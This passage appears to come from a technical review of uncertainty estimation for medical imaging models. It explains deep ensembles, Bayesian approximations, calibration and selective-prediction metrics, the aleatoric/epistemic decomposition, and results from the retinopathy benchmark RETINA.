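If five members predict 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9 days, with variances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, the combined mean is 5 days. The average variance, 1.6, represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the five means, 4.4, represents epistemic uncertainty. The total variance is 6.0, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 days. If the networks predicted only a mean, the ensemble would miss the aleatoric part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found on a small artificial problem that leaving out the learned variance gave worse uncertainty estimates.

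McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a study of ensembles that predict El Niño, explain that the averaged prediction also never has a worse loss than its members have on average, provided that the loss is convex, as the common ones are. One such loss is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Averaging lowers it by the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the outcomes. For patient B from the earlier example, whose five estimates were 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95, the members' scores average 0.824 and the ensemble's score is 0.5. The difference of 0.324 is the same whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax. For patient A, whose five estimates were identical, averaging doesn't change the score.

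The guarantee does not mean that an ensemble will beat its best member, although McAfee and Barnes found that ensembles usually did. They trained 100 networks per ensemble, and performance leveled off at about 10 to 20 networks.

### Why separate training runs disagree

A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training moves the weights downhill into one of them. The starting weights and the order of the films determine which one. Networks from different valleys fit the training films about equally well but may rely on different features. One network might rely mainly on the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, and another on the missing blood vessels beyond it. On most films the two signs occur together and the networks agree. If a skin fold looks like the line but the vessels are visible, they disagree.

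Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this explanation on photographs. Networks trained from different starts had almost unrelated weights, but this alone proves little because reordering a network's units changes its weights without changing its predictions. Stronger evidence is that the networks gave different labels to many of the same test images. Fort and colleagues also generated variants of one trained network by dropout, by sampling from two kinds of Gaussian around the recent training weights, and by moving the weights in random directions. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original's. At a given level of accuracy, networks from new random starts disagreed more than any of these variants did, and the difference grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. This is probably the main reason ensembles often do better than approximations that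 cover only one peak of the posterior.

Separate runs sometimes reach nearly the same solution, though. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites a finding that after an early point in training, runs that continue from the same weights with different shuffling stay in connected regions of low loss, so the runs have to separate early. If a hospital trains only the last layer on top of a frozen network, the loss has a single valley and every random start leads to nearly the same answer. Members can also share a mistake that comes from the training data. The network described earlier learned to use the upper right lung as a stand-in for pneumothorax from an excess of catheter cases. Five networks trained on those films would probably all learn the same shortcut and agree, so the ensemble would report low epistemic uncertainty.

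Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Bagging tries to increase disagreement by training each member on a different dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the original. Each member therefore sees only about 63% of the distinct examples, and losing the rest presumably hurts neural networks more than the extra variety helps.

Medical imaging groups often do something similar without meaning to. nnU-Net, the standard software for outlining organs and tumors on scans, splits the training data into five parts by default and trains five networks, each leaving out one part. These networks can be reused as an ensemble without further training. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in outlining tasks and found that seven of the ten that claimed to use deep ensembles had used networks trained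 this way.

Kirscher and colleagues then compared the two kinds of ensemble on three datasets where several experts had outlined each image. Accuracy was nearly the same. The true deep ensembles, whose members were each trained on all the data, had lower calibration error on every dataset, for example 0.179 against 0.199 on retinal photographs. They were also slightly better at flagging the worst outlines, but the difference was not statistically significant. The leave-one-part-out networks matched the experts' disagreements better on two of the three datasets. On patients from a different site or with unusual anatomy, neither kind was consistently better.

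### What the disagreement measures

Researchers disagree about what a deep ensemble is, and their answers affect how far a clinician should trust the spread of its predictions.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, regard the ensemble as an approximate BNN. On this view, ordinary training replaces the posterior with a single spike at the weights it finds, and an ensemble uses several spikes at different peaks:

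q(w) = (1/M) Σ δ(w − w_m)

Here δ is a distribution that puts all its probability on one point. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) derives the same formula from variational inference and proposes widening each δ slightly after training. If the ensemble does approximate the posterior in this way, disagreement between its members is a rough estimate of the epistemic uncertainty that the true posterior would give. The earlier comparison with HMC supports this interpretation, since the ensemble came closer to the sampled posterior than variational inference did.

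The main objection is that adding members does not make the approximation exact. McAfee and Barnes point out that every member sits at a peak of the posterior, so even an infinite ensemble would miss the probability around the peaks. The ensemble can also give groups of solutions the wrong weights. Suppose one group holds 90% of the posterior and gives a patient a 0.9 probability of pneumothorax, while the other holds 10% and gives 0.2. The correct average is 0.83. If training is equally likely to end in either group, the ensemble's average will approach 0.55 as members are added.

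Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, designed ensembles whose members train together and interact, and which do converge to a well-defined optimum. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) similarly adds a term to the training objective that pushes members apart. According to McAfee and Barnes, such methods have not done better than plain ensembles in practice, possibly because a large network has so many peaks that independent runs rarely end up at the same one.

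*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that deep ensembles learn their prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand, which is called empirical Bayes. The ELBO, the objective in variational inference, is the fit to the training data minus the divergence between q and the prior. If the prior can be any distribution, we can set it equal to q, and the divergence becomes zero. The best q then puts all its probability on the weights that fit the training data best, which are the weights each ensemble member is trained to find. Because these weights all fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. The ensemble's average is therefore an exact Bayesian average under the learned prior.

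The proof is correct but does little to show whether the disagreement between members is trustworthy. Any distribution over the best-fitting weights is equally good by this criterion, even one that puts all its probability on a single network, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer five members to one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues accept that it does not identify which of these priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that a prior this specific may be too strong. The theorem also assumes that every training run reaches the best possible fit, which weight decay and early stopping normally prevent.

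Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, leave out priors altogether and ask how much a prediction would change if the hospital had collected a different sample of patients and trained again. They estimate this with the bootstrap, which gives the training examples random weights and retrains. For large datasets, and under assumptions that neural networks may not meet, they prove that the result agrees with the Bayesian mutual information. With two outcomes, the mutual information is then approximately

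I ≈ Var(p) / 2p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability and Var(p) is its variance across training runs. The earlier example of five estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 has a variance of 0.02, and the formula gives the same 0.04 nats as the exact calculation. The formula also explains why that number was so small. The same spread counts for about five times as much around a probability of 5% as around 50%.

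Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the shuffling, and a part due to the choice of training data. An ordinary deep ensemble measures only the part due to the seed. To compare the two parts, they trained a full ensemble on each of 25 reweighted versions of every dataset (10 for ImageNet).

| Task | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's estimate relative to seed part |
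|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10 the ensemble captures 88% of the total (0.98 of 1.11), and on the skin lesions it captures 51% (0.84 of 1.66). The lesion dataset is by far the smallest, but size is not the only possible cause of the gap, because the lesion task is also the only medical one and used a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The bootstrap is less reliable with only 900 images. Still, a hospital with a small dataset should assume that its ensemble understates how much the predictions depend on which patients it happened to collect.

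Disagreement between ensemble members can be a useful warning even if it is not an exact posterior quantity. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles on simulated climate data from 1850 to 1949 and tested them on later, warmer decades. Disagreement increased as the climate moved away from the training conditions, while the aleatoric estimate became less reliable. Ensembles trained on longer periods disagreed less on the same test data, just as epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data.

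### Giving each member its own posterior

Deep ensembles cover several peaks of the posterior but ignore the region around each one, while SWAG and the Laplace approximation describe the region around a single peak. The two approaches can be combined by fitting a local posterior to each ensemble member and drawing several networks from that posterior. Wilson and Izmailov proposed a version of this and reported that it predicted better than a plain ensemble.

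Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, measured how close such a combination comes to the true posterior. They trained 50 networks with dropout on CIFAR-10, kept dropout on at prediction time, and compared the result with the published HMC samples.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Agreement with HMC (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
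|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90.7 | 0.059 | 100 | 71.1 |
| Plain ensemble | 88.8 | 0.028 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 90.8 | 0.057 | 94.1 | 76.3 |

Dropout brought the ensemble closer to the posterior, partly because Balabanov and colleagues tuned the dropout rate to match HMC. It improved accuracy by two points, but the dropout ensemble was less well calibrated than the plain one and worse on corrupted images, as the sampled posterior was. A clinic should therefore judge an ensemble by its predictions rather than by how well it approximates the posterior.

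The most systematic comparison is *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025). They trained 30 networks from different random starts for each of five combinations of network and task: two sizes of image network on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), a small language model that classifies film reviews, and a network that predicts the energy of molecules. They then fitted three local posteriors to every network: SWAG, last-layer Laplace, and last-layer Laplace refined by a normalizing flow, a series of transformations that can turn a Gaussian into distributions of other shapes. They also tried weight averaging, which moves each network to the center of its SWAG distribution but adds no spread.

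Jordahn and colleagues drew 30 random ensembles of each size (2, 5, 10 or 20 members) from these 30 networks. Every Bayesian version predicted with 200 sampled networks in total. The researchers ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5 for each ensemble and averaged the ranks over all the tasks. Each cell below gives the rank on log predictive density, then the rank on calibration error.

| Method | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
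|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.9 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
| Weight averaging | 3.5 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 2.6 / 2.3 | 2.6 / 2.3 |
| SWAG | 1.4 / 2.2 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 2.4 / 3.4 | 2.9 / 3.4 | 3.1 / 3.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 / 2.8 | 3.1 / 2.6 | 3.5 / 3.3 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.4 / 3.7 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 / 1.8 | 3.2 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 3.6 / 3.6 |

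A single plain network is worst on log predictive density and tied for worst on calibration, but an ensemble of 10 or 20 plain networks is best on both. Ensembles of weight-averaged networks, which also have no local spread, come second at those sizes.

Jordahn and colleagues looked for a flaw in how they had built the Bayesian ensembles. Drawing more than 200 samples did not improve them, and learning a separate weight for each member from the data gave almost equal weights. Shrinking the local posteriors did help. Multiplying their covariances by a factor below 1 improved log predictive density on the two photograph datasets in every case except SWAG with five members on CIFAR-10.

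One likely explanation is that the Bayesian ensembles are underconfident. Averaging over members already pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle, and averaging over each member's local posterior pulls them further. Jordahn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an ensemble of well-calibrated members can be underconfident as a whole. If five doctors have each seen slightly different evidence and each put the chance of pneumothorax at 80%, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure, but their average is still 80%. Jordahn and colleagues tuned each local posterior for its own network, and they suggest that tuning all the members together might work better.

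Monte Carlo dropout was an exception on the film reviews and the molecules, where dropout ensembles beat plain ones even with 20 members. Jordahn and colleagues attribute this to dropout's extra regularization during training, which improves the individual networks.

The Bayesian ensembles were better at every size at telling unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs from familiar ones. With 10 or more members, the advantage was small, and the same ensembles gave worse probabilities on familiar inputs. The best approximation for detecting unfamiliar inputs depended on the task.

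### When a clinic can afford only two to five members

Few clinical projects will train ensembles of 10 or 20 members. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain tumor scans, stopped at three because each training run took about 29 hours. At that rate, five members would take six days on the same hardware, and 20 more than three weeks. This limit on ensemble size is typical of work with three-dimensional scans.

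The CIFAR-100 results give an idea of what a clinic gains from each extra member. In each cell, the first number is log predictive density (higher is better) and the second is calibration error (lower is better).

| Members | Plain networks | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 / 0.066 | −0.960 / 0.020 | −0.997 / 0.025 |
| 2 | −0.885 / 0.019 | −0.863 / 0.037 | −0.884 / 0.032 |
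| 5 | −0.799 / 0.034 | −0.802 / 0.063 | −0.813 / 0.064 |
| 20 | −0.755 / 0.049 | −0.772 / 0.079 | −0.779 / 0.082 |

Adding a second plain network improves log predictive density by 0.137, while making a single network Bayesian with SWAG improves it by 0.062, so a clinic that can train another network should usually do that first. If it can run only one network, SWAG's local posterior is clearly worth having, and it cuts the calibration error by more than half. With two members, a SWAG ensemble still has better log predictive density than a plain one but is less well calibrated. With five, the plain ensemble is as good or better on both measures here, although SWAG ranks slightly ahead on log predictive density across all five tasks.

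In most of these experiments, SWAG stored the equivalent of about 100 networks for each member, so five SWAG members took far more memory than 20 plain ones. Last-layer Laplace adds very little memory, and Jordahn and colleagues recommend it when memory is limited. Otherwise, they recommend adding plain members.

A hospital may still have reason to choose Bayesian members if it cares more about detecting unfamiliar scans than about exact probabilities on familiar ones. The trade-off is mild with two or five members. However, none of the five tasks was medical, and the ranking at these sizes is close enough that it could easily change on a hospital's own data. The safest approach is to compare a plain and a last-layer Laplace version on local validation cases, since the Laplace version doesn't require retraining the network.

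### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods are designed to provide an ensemble's benefits without training and storing M full networks. Shared-weight ensembles keep one large set of weights and give each member a small set of its own. In BatchEnsemble, a well-known example from 2020, each member rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and each extra member adds only 1,024 numbers. Prediction still requires one pass per member.

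Snapshot ensembles save training time by taking all their members from a single training run. The training step size repeatedly falls and jumps back up, and the method saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. The jumps are meant to push the weights out of one valley of the loss and into another. Fort and colleagues later found that networks saved along an ordinary training run make very similar predictions, so copies saved without the jumps would add little to the ensemble.

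Full ensembles of large pretrained models need especially large amounts of computation, so researchers ensemble small additions to the models instead. A LoRA adapter leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each layer. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 weights, while the layer itself has 589,824. *ST-LoRA* (2026) combines adapters with snapshots by saving five adapters from a single training run. It was tested on agricultural images, so it is still unclear whether the five adapters would disagree enough to flag an unusual X-ray.

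Training several last layers on one frozen pretrained network takes the least compute, but there is good medical evidence that it does not work. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four last layers from different random starts on each of 11 public pretrained image networks, including one trained on biomedical images. They trained them to outline polyps, the left chamber of the heart, brain tumors and two structures in the eye, and scored each outline by its overlap with the experts' outline. In the five networks they examined most closely, the correlation across images between the scores of two last layers on the same network averaged at least 0.96. The last layers failed on the same images, and often in the same places. This is the single-valley problem described above. Last-layer Laplace may be a better choice here because it measures the width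 of the valley instead of looking for others, but it cannot correct errors in the frozen features either.

Using different pretrained networks helped, but less than one might hope. Choi and colleagues defined a failure as an overlap score in roughly the bottom third, and calculated how many independent members a group is worth:

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the members' failures. Four members with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.1 independent ones. Groups of four different pretrained networks had average effective sizes between 1.56 and 2.92, depending on the task. Fine-tuning the pretrained networks on the medical images did not consistently raise this number.

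Test-time augmentation runs a single trained network on flipped or otherwise altered copies of the patient's image and uses the variation between its predictions to estimate uncertainty. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared it with deep ensembles on four datasets. The ensembles were significantly better on skin lesions and one set of retinal images, significantly worse on another retinal set, and no different on polyps. The retinal set where the ensembles did worse had 16 training images, while the one where they did better had 520. That fits with Jain and Bates's finding that ensembles miss more of the uncertainty when data are scarce, although four datasets are too few to be sure.

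Finally, a clinic could train one larger network. According to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, Taiga Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble also produces probabilities as good as the ensemble's. But the larger network returns only one probability per film, so it could not distinguish patient A from patient B.

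## How is the quality of an uncertainty estimate measured?

Uncertainty estimates can only be tested indirectly. A radiologist can find out whether a patient had a pneumothorax, but that single outcome doesn't show whether 70% was the right probability to give beforehand. Tests therefore either pool many patients or check whether the model's uncertainty was high in cases that warranted it.

### Calibration error

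Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into bins by predicted probability. In each bin it compares the average prediction with the share of patients who turned out to be ill:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |observed share_b − average prediction_b|

Here bin b holds n_b of the N patients. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.9 and 80 of them are ill. The gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency is 0.10, which adds 0.01 to the ECE in a test set of 1,000 patients. Chance alone would typically move the count by about three patients, so a shortfall of ten is a real error. With only 20 patients in the bin, chance produces a gap of about 0.05 on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a nonzero ECE on a small clinical test set.

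Errors within a bin can also cancel. If a model predicts a 0.82 probability of illness for 50 patients, all of whom are ill, and 0.98 for another 50, of whom 40 are ill, the bin's average prediction and its observed share of ill patients are both 0.90. The bin's gap is therefore zero, even though the prediction for each group is off by 0.18.

Machine-learning papers usually bin by confidence in the chosen answer instead of the probability of disease, which is how Gheiji and colleagues define calibration. For a rare disease, confidence binning mostly measures how well the model recognizes healthy people. If a model reports a pneumothorax on 10 of 1,000 films with 95% confidence and is right on five, those ten films add only 0.0045 to the ECE.

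### Brier score and log-likelihood

The Brier score and the log-likelihood (the log predictive density of the earlier tables) need no bins, and both are strictly proper scoring rules. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, set out the standard result that the expected loss under such a rule is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, plus the uncertainty in the true probabilities. Nobody knows that uncertainty for real patients, so a Brier score of 0.10 may be the best possible on difficult films but poor on easy ones.

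The log-likelihood is also very sensitive to single cases. If the model gave a film's recorded label a probability of one in a million, perhaps because someone mislabeled the film, its loss is 13.8 nats. If the other 999 films average 0.05, that one film raises the total by more than a quarter. The Brier score is less sensitive because no film can add more than 2 to the total.

### Good probabilities and good rankings

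Deciding which patients to refer requires ranking them by how uncertain the model's predictions are. This ranking is usually measured by the AUROC (also called AUC) for errors, which is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a random right one. The AUROC can disagree completely with the measures above.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax. A "constant" model gives every X-ray a probability of 0.10. A "ranking" model gives 0.001 to 800 X-rays, none of which show a pneumothorax, and 0.02 to the other 200, half of which do. Both models classify every X-ray as healthy, so both are 90% accurate and miss the same 100 patients.

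| Measure | Constant model | Ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.097 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.394 |
| AUROC for errors (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Error rate after referring the 200 least certain films | 10% | 0% |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score and log-likelihood, but it can't help choose which films to refer, so 200 of them would have to be picked at random. The ranking model is badly calibrated, with 98% confidence on films where it is right half the time, yet referring those films removes every error.

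The ranking model is also easy to repair. Replacing 0.02 with 0.5 and 0.001 with 0 keeps the films in the same order and lowers the Brier score to 0.10. No such replacement can help the constant model, because it gives every film the same score.

### The risk-coverage curve

The AUROC for errors covers all possible referral rates, but a clinic has to pick one. Selective prediction accepts the model's answers on the cases where its uncertainty is lowest and refers the rest. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The most common single-number summary of this curve is the area under it (AURC), where lower is better.

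*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that AURC gives too much weight to the model's most confident errors. If the single most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and stays high until the model has accepted many more cases. The paper proposed generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by all patients instead of only the accepted ones. The area under the generalized risk curve, AUGRC, is the average chance that a patient receives a wrong answer that nobody reviews.

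In the following example, two uncertainty scores rank a model's answers for the same ten patients, from most confident (position 1) to least confident. Two of the answers are wrong.

| Positions of the two errors | AUROC for errors (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.110 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.44 | 0.174 | 0.120 |

By AURC the score in the second row is far better, and by the other two measures it is slightly worse. A third of the area in the first row comes from the point where the clinic accepts one patient in ten, which few clinics would do. On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC for errors:

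AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

AUGRC and AUROC therefore always rank two uncertainty scores for the same predictions in the same order. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five of them. Clinical studies have started to report both, including *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

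Either area can be favorable even when a method does poorly at the referral rate a clinic uses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method with a favorable area that was better than its rivals at 50–70% coverage but worse at 80%, where it missed more critical cases. A hospital whose radiologists can review one film in five should look at the 80% point first.

### Accuracy after referral

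Papers often report accuracy on the cases that remain after referral. This accuracy depends on both the model's skill and the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and skill often matters more. Suppose a hospital refers 20% of its films. A model with 95% accuracy and random uncertainty estimates still has about 95% accuracy on the rest. A model with 70% accuracy and a perfect uncertainty ranking can reach only 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5%, because only 70% of its answers were right before referral.

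A model with overall accuracy p cannot exceed an accuracy of min(1, p/c) when it answers only a fraction c of cases (its coverage), whatever uncertainty score selects them. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, used this limit to test language models on the diagnosis of rare diseases. Eight small models put the correct ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. Even if their uncertainty scores ranked the cases perfectly, their accuracy on the most certain 10% of cases could not exceed 46%.

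The AUROC for errors has the opposite weakness because it doesn't measure how accurate the model is. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that evidential networks, which predict a whole distribution over probabilities in one pass, were the best at detecting their own errors on ImageNet photographs. They were not the best on accuracy after referral because they were less accurate overall. The fairest test of an uncertainty score compares it with other scores on the same set of predictions.

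That comparison needs patients with confirmed diagnoses, because Jiang and colleagues proved that nobody can tell from the scores alone which of two confidence measures will select better. Two hospitals could have identical scores and accuracy, while one measure is better at identifying errors in the first hospital and the other is better in the second.

### Disease prevalence

Clinicians often also want the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on how common the disease is.

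| Per 1,000 films | Trauma center, 100 ill | Outpatient clinic, 10 ill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | 90 | 9 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The model separates ill from healthy patients equally well at both sites, but a positive result implies a different probability of disease at each. Calibration also changes between the sites. A film that should get a 50% probability of pneumothorax at the trauma center should get about 8% at the clinic, assuming that ill and healthy lungs look the same at both. A model that was perfectly calibrated at the trauma center would therefore greatly overestimate the probability of pneumothorax at the clinic, although its AUROC would not change. Referral has a similar effect, because the disease is usually more or less common among the remaining patients than in the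 original group.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another common test is the AUROC for telling out-of-distribution images from familiar ones, like the digit-detection scores given earlier. Researchers use it as an indirect test of epistemic uncertainty, which should be high for images unlike the training data.

The result depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the best detector was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The team had tuned it on images with one level of damage, and its advantage disappeared at the next level up. It was also useless for finding errors among ordinary images. A high score on this test doesn't mean that the model was wrong about the unfamiliar images. A model that reads films from a new scanner correctly and confidently gets a lower score.

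The rarity of unfamiliar inputs also matters. Tests often use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. But if only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones raises about 110 false alarms for each unfamiliar image it catches.

In *probly*, a software package and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction on ImageNet, but deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting very unfamiliar images. A hospital choosing between the two therefore has to know whether it needs selective prediction or detection of unfamiliar images.

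### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be measured separately?

The entropy split gives each patient an aleatoric and an epistemic number, but neither has a true value to compare it with. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether the two numbers at least carry different information. For all twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, ranking the ImageNet images by either number gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 (1 means an identical order).

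Some correlation is unavoidable, because the images that people find ambiguous are also rarer in the training data. The team estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attributed the rest to the formula. They suggested using two separate methods instead. Entropy from an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only 0.15.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, replied that a correlation proves nothing by itself. If the true uncertainties rise and fall together, good estimates of them must do so too. Their alternative is to change one kind of uncertainty on purpose and see which number moves. Training on 1% to 100% of the data should change only the epistemic number. Randomly shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels should change only the aleatoric one.

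For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic uncertainty estimate worked almost perfectly. It changed with the amount of data and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the label noise. The aleatoric estimate changed with the noise, but it also had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of changing the amount of data, which should have been zero.

A likely reason is that networks trained on little data are overconfident. In an artificial problem where Alamri and colleagues knew the true probabilities, adding data made such a network both more uncertain and more accurate in its probabilities. The "irreducible" part of the uncertainty therefore depends on how much the network has learned.

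Pretraining made it harder to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the epistemic estimates were very small and almost completely mixed up with the aleatoric ones. Many hospitals build their models by fine-tuning pretrained networks. The tests also apply only to whole datasets, so they cannot show whether the separation is right for an individual patient.

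The formula itself is disputed. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* compares two models. The first represents complete ignorance by giving equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1. The second gives equal weight to 0 and 1 and none to the values between. The mutual information is 0.19 nats for the first and 0.69, the maximum, for the second. The formula therefore assigns complete ignorance less than a third of the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. It also assigns the first model 0.5 nats of aleatoric uncertainty, although complete ignorance includes not knowing how noisy the outcome is.

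Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that small ensembles also limit how large the epistemic part can be when the average probability is low, which matters for rare diseases. If five networks give a film an average pneumothorax probability of 2%, the epistemic part is largest when four predict 0% and one predicts 10%. It is then 0.033 nats, and the aleatoric part is 0.065. With fifty networks and the same average, the epistemic part could reach 0.098 nats, with no aleatoric part, if one network predicted 100% and the others 0%. In their experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest networks, and the aleatoric part was often better at detecting unfamiliar images.

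Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Suppose none of a hospital's patients has a certain new type of heart valve, and half of the plausible networks would mistake its shadow for a collapsed lung. More X-rays from the same patients would never show which networks are right, but a single X-ray of the valve with a confirmed diagnosis would. This uncertainty is epistemic if measured by mutual information, but not if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that vanishes with more training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification can satisfy both definitions.

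Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two terms cover too many ideas, and that mutual information can be a poor estimate of what people use it to measure, though it still helps in choosing which data to collect. According to Alamri and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Yusuf Sale and colleagues defends the distinction. Like Gillis and Trappenberg, Sale and colleagues hold that the label depends on the modeling setup, and they attribute the reported failures to particular formulas. This seems right, but it does not justify the entropy split, the formula most clinical studies use. A hospital can still use the aleatoric or epistemic number to refer cases or detect unusual films if that number passes the tests above on local cases, but it should not tell a clinician that the uncertainty about a patient is irreducible just because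 the aleatoric number is high.

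## How reliable are these estimates on clinical data?

When test patients resemble the training patients, referring the least certain cases removes most of a model's errors, and the choice of uncertainty method matters little. Studies disagree about what happens when the two groups differ. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of data each study used and how its patients differed.

### Retinal photographs from another country

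*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) presents RETINA, a benchmark first released in 2021 that covers most of the methods described above. The team trained image networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Each network decided whether an eye had at least moderate disease, the point at which international guidelines recommend seeing an ophthalmologist. The team trained on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, a US collection in which about a fifth of the eyes are positive. They tested on 42,670 more from EyePACS and on 2,929 from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients and cameras and noisier pictures.

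The team used no Indian photographs for training or tuning. They ranked the test photographs by total entropy, referred the least certain 50% or 70%, and scored each model on the rest. Each ensemble had three members. Each cell gives AUC, then accuracy, both in percent, on the Indian photographs.

| Method | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 92.2 / 86.2 | 80.1 / 87.6 | 55.4 / 85.4 |
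| Deep ensemble | 94.2 / 87.5 | 91.2 / 92.4 | 67.4 / 90.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 / 86.8 | 87.4 / 88.1 | 65.3 / 88.2 |
| Function-space BNN | 94.1 / 87.6 | 90.6 / 90.7 | 77.2 / 89.8 |
| Mean-field BNN | 91.4 / 84.1 | 93.8 / 92.1 | 93.0 / 92.7 |
| Ensemble of mean-field BNNs | 93.2 / 87.0 | 94.9 / 93.7 | 94.2 / 94.0 |
| Radial mean-field BNN | 90.7 / 71.8 | 82.0 / 81.5 | 66.4 / 85.9 |

On the US photographs, referral raised the accuracy of every method. The deep ensemble made 97 errors per 1,000 photographs, and 14 remained after it referred half. On the Indian photographs, it made 125 errors per 1,000, and 38 remained after it referred half. Referring 70% left 30 errors, compared with about 38 if the photographs had been referred at random. At 70% referral, the single plain network did slightly worse than random, with 44 errors left against 41.

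The last increase in the referral rate, from 50% to 70%, sent the clinician 200 more photographs per 1,000, but the ensemble had misread only about eight of them. It misread 30 of the 300 it was most confident about, so its most confident predictions were less reliable than its moderately confident ones.

### Why AUC can fall while accuracy rises

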